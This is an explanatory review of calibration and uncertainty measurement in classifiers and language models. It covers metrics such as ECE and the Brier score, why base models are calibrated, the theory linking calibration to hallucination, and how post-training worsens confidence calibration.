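# Calibration and Uncertainty Estimation: From Classifier Reliability Research to Frontier Language Models

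## What is calibration, and how is it measured in a language model?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. Suppose a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about seventy of those days. If it rains on only forty, the service has overstated the chance of rain. The same check applies to any system that attaches probabilities to its answers, including image classifiers and large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots.

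Meteorologists worked on the problem first. They had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that researchers still use. Machine-learning researchers later studied calibration in classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" and "dog". Their interest rose sharply after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the new networks of the day were accurate but badly calibrated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 major metrics, with roughly ten new ones a year since 2017.

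Before language models took over the field, four techniques dominated work on classifiers' confidence:

- Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw scores by one fitted number, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme.
- An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose average gives the prediction and whose disagreement signals doubt.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off random units on each run, as a cheap substitute for an ensemble.
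- Selective prediction withholds an answer whenever confidence falls below a threshold.

Language model researchers adopted parts of this work unchanged. For other parts, they kept a metric but dropped the method, or kept only the idea and built something new around it. Many of their disagreements depend on what they measured and how, so the measurements come first.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

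Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, then

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, eighty of every hundred predictions it makes at confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration applies to groups of predictions because a single answer is either right or wrong, which can't match a confidence strictly between 0 and 1.

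Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A very inaccurate model can still be perfectly calibrated, for example if it gets 30% of questions right and assigns 30% confidence to every answer.

A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a weather service could announce "30%" every morning and be calibrated over the year, but the forecast wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give a similar example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every photograph in a set of half dogs and half cats. Such forecasts lack discrimination, the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model can also have discrimination without being calibrated.

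### The metrics on one example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. Of the 100 answers it gives at 90% confidence, 70 are right, and of the 100 it gives at 60% confidence, 60 are right. Its overall accuracy is 65%.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the 60% group lies on the diagonal, but the 90% group falls below it, at 70% accuracy, because the model is overconfident on those answers. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents.

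Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Real confidences rarely repeat exactly, so the analyst sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the number of answers there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the example the gaps are 0.20 and 0, each with weight one half, so ECE is 0.10.

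If the model instead gives every answer a confidence of 65%, its overall accuracy, all 200 answers fall in one bin with an accuracy of 65%, and ECE drops to zero. ECE has improved even though the confidences no longer help tell right answers from wrong ones. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes this objection but adds that a very high ECE is still a reliable sign of trouble. The objection is serious when someone tunes a system to lower its ECE, because moving all confidences towards the average is one way to do that.

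The Brier score avoids that trap. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the 90% group, the 70 correct answers contribute $0.1^2$ each and the 30 wrong ones contribute $0.9^2$ each, so the group averages 0.25. The 60% group averages 0.24, so the mean Brier score is 0.245.

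The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution the outcome really comes from, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected penalty is

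$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. Plain absolute error fails the test. With $p = 0.7$, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30, so a forecaster graded that way should exaggerate.

Strictly proper scores also split into parts, which Lane gives as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration part, resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right. For the 200 answers, the sum is $0.0200 - 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245$. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the questions being hard for this model. Overconfidence adds 0.02, and resolution subtracts only 0.0025 because the model's confidence does little to separate its better answers from its worse ones.

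The log score, also known as negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is strictly proper too:

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[z_i \ln c_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident errors. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 2.3 to the sum, one at 99% adds 4.6, and one at 100% makes the score infinite. A few incorrectly graded questions can therefore dominate a log score, while the Brier penalty for any one answer never exceeds 1.

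Discrimination needs a different measure, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 with perfect separation. The example has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which make 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and the two tie in 4,500, so AUROC is $(2800 + 2250)/9100$, or about 0.55.

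An accuracy-coverage curve shows discrimination in practical terms by plotting a system's accuracy against its coverage, the share of questions it answers. With a confidence threshold between 60% and 90%, the example model answers half of the questions and gets 70% of those right, compared with 65% if it answers everything. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes such a curve by the area under it, which averages accuracy over many thresholds.

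The table compares three sets of confidences for the same 200 answers: the original set, a constant 65%, and a corrected set that lowers 90% to 70% and leaves 60% unchanged.

| | Original (90% / 60%) | Constant 65% | Corrected (70% / 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| Log score | 0.719 | 0.647 | 0.642 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 70% | 65% | 70% |

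ECE does not distinguish the constant forecast from the corrected one. The corrected and original forecasts have the same AUROC because the correction leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The corrected forecast has the best Brier and log scores, though narrowly, and the constant forecast scores better than the original on both. A good proper score therefore does not guarantee good discrimination, so a careful study reports at least one measure of calibration and one of discrimination.

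### Bias in the measurements

ECE can also miss errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 82% confidence and gets 88 right, then gives 100 at 88% confidence and gets 82 right. Its confidence is off by six points at both levels. With ten equal-width bins, however, all 200 answers fall in the bin from 80% to 90%, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but cannot exaggerate it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 for a recalibrated classifier using the usual 15 bins. Finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice as large.

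Small samples bias ECE in the opposite direction, making it too high. If ten answers each have a true 80% chance of being right, exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time, and any other result registers as miscalibration. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the confidence pattern of a real image classifier and drew a million samples of 200 predictions from it. The standard 15-bin ECE was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it matters most when researchers want to show that a fix for miscalibration has worked. Bins with equal numbers of answers did better than bins of equal width. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used ten equal-count bins in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study of calibration in large language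 models, whereas Guo and colleagues had used equal-width bins. ECEs from different papers are hard to compare unless the bins and sample sizes are similar.

Differences in accuracy also affect comparisons of calibration between models. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that attaches the same confidence $q$ to every answer and has accuracy $a$. Its ECE is $|a - q|$ and its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1-2q)$. If two models both attach 90% confidence to every answer, one with 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.25, while one with 85% accuracy has an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.13. Across 40 comparisons of real language models, larger gaps in accuracy tended to come with larger gaps in ECE in the opposite direction (a correlation of −0.67). When Yang and colleagues compared two models only on questions that both got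 right or both got wrong, the calibration ranking often reversed.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what ECE is used for. A model that always sounds 90% sure serves users better if it is right 85% of the time than if it is right less often, and ECE correctly reflects that. But a researcher would be wrong to treat the lower ECE as evidence that the stronger model's confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

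### One answer, several confidences

All of these metrics need two inputs for each answer, a confidence and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. A classifier provides the confidence directly. It computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The largest probability is the confidence. Because the classes are mutually exclusive, the probability of "cat" is the probability of one definite claim.

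A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer, made up of the tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, to a question $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_n \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x)\cdot P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\cdots P(w_n \mid x, w_1 \ldots w_{n-1}).$$

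Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its answer. The product of these probabilities is small for long answers, whatever their merit, so researchers often take the geometric mean per token instead. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) describes this fix as effective in practice but with little theory behind it.

The deeper difficulty is that a language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and different strings can make the same claim. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The first two answers make the same claim, so the model gives that claim a probability of 0.9. The probability of the most likely string is only 0.5, which makes the model seem seriously unsure of the answer when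 most of its uncertainty is about phrasing. Adding up the probabilities of every wording of a claim would solve the problem, but it is impossible to list them all.

Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways. They gave the model lettered options, so that each answer was a single token such as "B" and its probability was not split among paraphrases. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and they measured the probability it assigned to "True", which they call P(True).

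A second kind of signal is verbalized confidence, which the model writes in its own text, such as "I am 80% sure" or "probably". It works without access to the model's internal probabilities, and it is what users see. Sampling-based confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning. With the probabilities above, about nine in ten samples would give Paris in some form. To compute semantic entropy, their measure of uncertainty, Farquhar and colleagues use a second model to group sampled answers that imply each other. They acknowledge that agreement among samples does not expose a common misconception the model has learned, because the model will repeat it every time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also count behaviour such as hedging and refusing, because readers infer confidence from it even when the model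 gives no number.

These signals can disagree about the same answer, and a single signal can change depending on how researchers measure it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer and its verbalized confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probabilities. When the answer followed the bare question, token confidence averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.568, below the 0.702 of verbalized confidence. When it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, token confidence averaged 0.732 and had an AUROC of 0.757, above verbalized confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text reversed which signal had the higher AUROC by more than statistical noise could explain. A comparison of the two signals is therefore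 hard to interpret unless it specifies the prompt used to measure token probabilities.

Correctness also becomes harder to judge. Many studies grade a free-text answer by its word overlap with a reference answer and count it as correct above some cutoff. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied that cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on trivia questions. An uncertainty measure built from token probabilities had a lower AUROC than the other measures at cutoffs below 0.2 but the highest at cutoffs above 0.8. Huang and colleagues also point out that some uncertainty measures range from zero to infinity, so ECE does not apply to them.

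None of the metrics separates the causes of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when a model is unsure of an obscure date that its training text barely mentioned, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part no data would remove, as with the next toss of a fair coin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also classify uncertainty from questions with several valid answers as aleatoric. A confidence of 60% could reflect either kind, but looking something up helps only when the uncertainty is epistemic.

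### The stages of training

A language model's confidence also depends on which stages of training it has completed. Pretraining adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make each actual next token in an enormous body of text more probable. This training minimizes the log score, applied to tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably behave like an assistant.

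Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training", and they usually combine several methods. One method, supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token training on a much smaller set of example conversations that show how an assistant should respond.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

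Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The model attempts each problem, often many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the standard form, which *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) uses as a baseline, the reward depends only on correctness, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

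## Why are pretrained language models calibrated when image classifiers were not?

### How image classifiers became overconfident

Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older one, a five-layer network called LeNet, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The newer one, a 110-layer network called ResNet, classified more photographs correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This surprised them because a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems.

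Guo and colleagues then varied the features of networks that had changed in the meantime. Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider. It also got worse with batch normalization, which speeds up training by stabilizing the signals between layers, and with less weight decay, which penalizes large parameters and which developers had mostly stopped relying on. They did not claim that these correlations proved a cause, but their training curves suggested one.

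A classifier learns by minimizing the log score on its training images. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can lower the score further only by becoming more confident. If it gets every training image right with confidence $c$, its score is $-\ln c$, which is 0.105 at 90% confidence and 0.010 at 99%. The same change makes its score on new images worse. If it gets 73% of new images right, its log score on them is 0.58 at 73% confidence, 0.70 at 90% and 1.25 at 99%.

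Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in a 110-layer ResNet. Late in training, the network's log score on test images got worse while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who cared about accuracy had good reason to keep training, even though this made the predicted probabilities worse.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested whether newer and larger image models were worse calibrated, using 180 models from 16 families. The best recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older ones. They included vision transformers, which use an architecture first designed for language. Within most families, larger models had slightly higher calibration error on ordinary photographs but lower error on blurred or otherwise altered ones. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully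 explained the differences between families, and Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture played a role.

### Base models on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, including on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for the models, and TruthfulQA, a set built around common human misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the researchers saw no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

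The result depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and giving it twenty solved examples did not fix this. With "none of the above" as an option, the model must judge whether each of the other options is right rather than just compare them.

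True-or-false questions also require that judgment, and the largest model did well on them, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. It was worse at judging its own answers than options written by people. The probability it gave to "True" for its own answers was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% without solved examples, but reasonably well calibrated with them.

More recent base models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the calibration of six of them on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They computed ECE over the confidence in all four options, first from the probabilities of the option letters and then from the percentages the model wrote when asked about each option in turn.

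| Base model | Accuracy | ECE, letter probabilities | ECE, written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The letter probabilities are fairly well calibrated, though the larger Gemma model's are worse than the smaller one's. The written percentages are poorly calibrated. Pretraining gives little reason to expect better, because it trains the model to predict the percentages that people write, and those don't depend on how often this particular model is right.

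### Base models on open questions

The letter of a multiple-choice answer is a single token, and pretraining directly rewards good probabilities for single tokens. Open-ended questions are a harder test because the training loss applies to specific wordings, while the confidence being tested is in the answer's meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) reports more than 650 evaluations on open-ended questions, covering base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

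They measured confidence by sampling. For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The model counted as right if that group matched the reference answer.

Of the four question sets, GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level math, TriviaQA contains trivia, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that were hard for OpenAI's models of the time. The prompts led the model to answer with a short phrase, with a full sentence or, for math questions, after reasoning step by step.

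Base models were well calibrated in nearly every evaluation where they answered with a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as far larger ones, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. That may be partly because larger models were better at using the lettered format, a skill that sampling does not require.

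### Why next-token training should produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results with an argument about missed opportunities. Suppose that on questions where a base model is 70% confident, its most probable answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple repair is to multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.643 whenever confidence is 70%, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers the model's confidence to 60%.

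The repair lowers the training loss. On the 60% of questions where the favourite is right, the probability of the reference text shrinks by a factor of 0.6/0.7. On the other 40%, it grows by a factor of 0.4/0.3. The average change in log loss is

$$-0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} - 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx -0.023.$$

The wording of the reference text makes no difference, because the change multiplies the probability of every wording of an answer by the same factor. Pretraining minimizes this loss, so a well-trained base model should already include the change. The same reasoning applies at every other confidence level.

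To state this in general, let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence on question $x$ and $A(x)$ the set of all wordings of its favourite answer. A repair is a function $\tau$ that assigns each level of confidence an adjustment between −1 and 1, and it changes the probability of each text $z$ to

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c(x))} & \text{if } z \in A(x),\\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

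A model is locally loss-optimal if no repair of this form lowers its expected loss on new questions. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when it is locally loss-optimal. They also proved an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated and nearly locally loss-optimal.

The proof extends a result about ordinary classifiers from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). If answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, no other number would score better under a proper scoring rule. Conversely, if there is any gap between confidence and accuracy, a repair like the one above would lower the loss. Requiring that no such repair can lower the loss is much weaker than requiring the best possible model. A model that has learned little geography could lower its loss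 by learning more, but if its confidence already matches its poor accuracy, no repair of this kind will help.

The theorem does not show that training finds the available repairs, and Błasiok and colleagues give a simple case in which it cannot. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a class by fitting an S-shaped curve. Suppose that values in class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and values in class 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is then 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. A smooth S-curve cannot follow those steps, so even the curve with the lowest log loss is miscalibrated. A deep network is more flexible, because a few extra layers are enough to adjust its output.

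Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume, without proof, that a base model has already made every repair it can easily learn. The closest result they cite shows that if small networks can carry out a set of repairs, then after minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks, none of those repairs would lower the loss by much. Actual training only approximates this minimum, but the assumption is modest because it does not require the model to be optimal in any other respect.

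### Why the model must be able to predict its own answer

Unlike an image classifier, a language model does not output its confidence in a meaning, so it cannot adjust that confidence directly. To make Paris a less likely answer to "What is the capital of France?", it has to change the probabilities of the tokens that lead to that answer, starting with the first.

The definition of a repair determines how much each token must change. Let $g$ be the probability that the finished answer will be the favourite one, given that the model writes a certain token next. The repair multiplies that token's probability by

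$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and then rescales. In the example, $e^{\tau}$ is 0.643. A first token "Paris" has $g = 1$ and shrinks by a factor of 0.643, while "Rome" has $g = 0$ and keeps its weight. The token "The" could open a sentence about either city. If 70% of such sentences end in Paris, its factor is 0.75.

The repair requires $g$ at each step and the model's overall confidence before it writes anything. It uses only the probability that the model will give each answer, so the model does not need to know which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit added to the model could carry out the repair if these probabilities were available. It is again a conjecture that training would learn such a circuit.

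The argument implies that a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers, so its calibration can be predicted without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles. They added a small trainable component (a LoRA adapter) to each model and trained it to predict the original model's final answers directly from the question. Where the adapter came close to the original distribution, the original model was well calibrated. The cases with both a poor match and high calibration error were the ones with step-by-step reasoning and the one where the smallest model answered in full sentences.

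The correlation comes from only 15 data points, all from one model family and one question set. Most of the poor matches involved reasoning, so the correlation largely reflects one difference: whether the model answered immediately or reasoned first.

In the wider data, base models were well calibrated on both mathematical sets when they answered immediately and poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. On a hard problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps, so the theory does not guarantee calibration when the model reasons first.

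Base models that reason are underconfident, which may seem surprising. Suppose that 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right number and the other 20 are spread over different wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but its confidence, measured as its share of the attempts, is only 60%. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the attempts was often much lower than its accuracy.

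The theory also requires test questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a dataset that may not meet this condition, because a model that has learned a popular misconception from pretraining will repeat it confidently. Kadavath and colleagues got a good result on TruthfulQA, but this does not contradict the point, since their models only had to choose between the answers they were given.

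### What differed for image classifiers

The same theory explains why the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident. Calibration requires that no simple adjustment to a model's predictions would lower its loss on new data, but training lowers the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues point out that these losses diverged for the older classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues fitted on held-out images, worked because a simple adjustment could still lower the test loss.

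Many language models train on so much text that they see each passage only once. Each new batch therefore works almost like a test set, and the model gains little from becoming certain about passages it has already seen. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas classifier developers watched the error rate and often kept training while the loss got worse.

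One of Minderer and colleagues' findings fits this account less well. They compared versions of BiT, a ResNet-based family, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For one such network, the ECEs after temperature scaling were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, so a much larger pretraining dataset made almost no difference. However, every version finished its training on the same 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Because this final fit did not vary, the result is only weak evidence against the explanation from training loss, though architecture may matter as well.

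### Why a calibrated text generator makes things up

A base model can be well calibrated and still produce many falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor of text must give them some probability. A phone keyboard could use that probability to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a model that generates text from the same probabilities will produce similar sentences with made-up diners, restaurants and days, and these will almost certainly be false.

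Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in *Nature* that also proposes changes to how benchmarks score abstention, extended this reasoning to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They assume training text without any errors, and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let $s$ be the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, $N$ the number of examples and $K$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies

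$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

The role of $s$ comes from an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If 20% of the items in a large sample appear exactly once, then roughly 20% of future items will not have appeared in the sample. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will concern people whose birthdays were absent from the training text. A model that imitates the text faithfully will make such statements equally often. It has no way to pick the right date, so nearly all of them will be wrong.

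For birthdays, $K$ is 364. With $s = 0.2$ and 100 million examples, the bound gives an error rate of at least 18% minus $\delta$. With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9 and the bound falls below zero, so the result matters only for large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can have an error rate not much higher than $s$, so the bound is close to the best possible.

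The quantity $\delta$ is the gap between two shares: the share of the model's own output made up of answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/K$, and the share of real text made up of those same answers. Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small because, if the shares differed, multiplying the probabilities of all those answers by one constant, and then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1, would lower the loss. $\delta$ equals the rate at which the loss changes as that constant starts to move away from 1.

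The bound does not explain every fabrication. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training text, so $s$ is near zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also report that later experiments largely support the relationship between once-seen facts, calibration and error. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical study of that relationship, treats the two terms that involve $K$ and $N$ as negligible at realistic data sizes.

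### Generative calibration and confidence calibration

A model can avoid such errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint with the same theorem, describes a system that never fabricates because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and answers "I don't know" to everything else. In the birthday example, however, an error rate of zero requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.18. The system gives high probability to "I don't know" where real text would state a date, so its output has a different mix of statements from the text.

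Such a system loses generative calibration, the match between how often a model produces a kind of statement and how often that kind of statement occurs in real text. It can keep confidence calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy that the earlier experiments measured.

Suppose someone asks a base model for the birthday of a person who doesn't appear in its training data. An ideal base model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, which matches the 1 in 365 chance that any one date is right. But the model outputs a single date, and the reader doesn't see the 0.3%. Another model could answer "I don't know", or name a date and add that it is almost certainly wrong. Either answer would worsen generative calibration, because it departs from the way birthdays appear in real text, but the model's estimate of its chance of being right could still be accurate. Kalai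 and Vempala note that researchers can often detect a model's fabrications from its token probabilities or by asking it further questions, which would be impossible if neither contained information about the model's uncertainty.

When Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", they can therefore only mean generative calibration. The best-known chart in this literature, which OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, measures a different kind. It shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The two kinds are easy to confuse because this result seems to illustrate the theorem. Kalai and Vempala reprint the chart as consistent with their theory, but they point out the difference. Their bound does not explain the loss of calibration in the chart, because a model can stop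 inventing birthdays and still give option B exactly the probability that B is right.

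## Why does post-training damage calibration?

### The size of the damage

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU by comparing the probability the model gave each option letter with how often that option was right. ECE was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. The model had not lost knowledge, since its average score on the exams OpenAI tested was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. OpenAI did not explain the rise in ECE or say which stage of post-training produced it.

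Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated two possible sources of the damage. They tested the post-trained versions of their six open models twice on MMLU, once with the same plain prompt as the base models and once with the chat template, the markup that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The table gives ECE over the probabilities of all four option letters.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
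|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, fine-tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat template added another 2.7. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points. That alone should lower the ECE of an overconfident model, so confidence must have risen much more than accuracy. In each family, the larger model lost at most about half as much calibration as the smaller one.

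Post-trained models were also less well calibrated when asked for their confidence in other ways. For P(True), ECE averaged 0.10 in the base models and 0.29 in the post-trained models with the chat template. For written percentages, it rose from 0.39 to 0.61.

Post-training also worsens calibration on open-ended questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Their exact figures need caution because one table shows accuracy falling after post-training in every pair and another shows it rising, although ECE rises in both.

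In their results, the chat template also matters more than it did on MMLU. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. Llama 3 8B made 18 such errors as a base model, 108 after post-training with a plain prompt, and 637 with the chat template. By these counts, the template accounts for most of the increase in Llama 3 8B, about two-thirds in Qwen3 8B and about half in Mistral 7B. Huang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the larger part to the changed weights. The comparison between base and post-trained models is imperfect because the base models' prompt included two solved examples that the post-trained models' plain prompt lacked.

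Commercial models still had this problem after GPT-4. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.21 for GPT-4o.

### How a reward changes confidence

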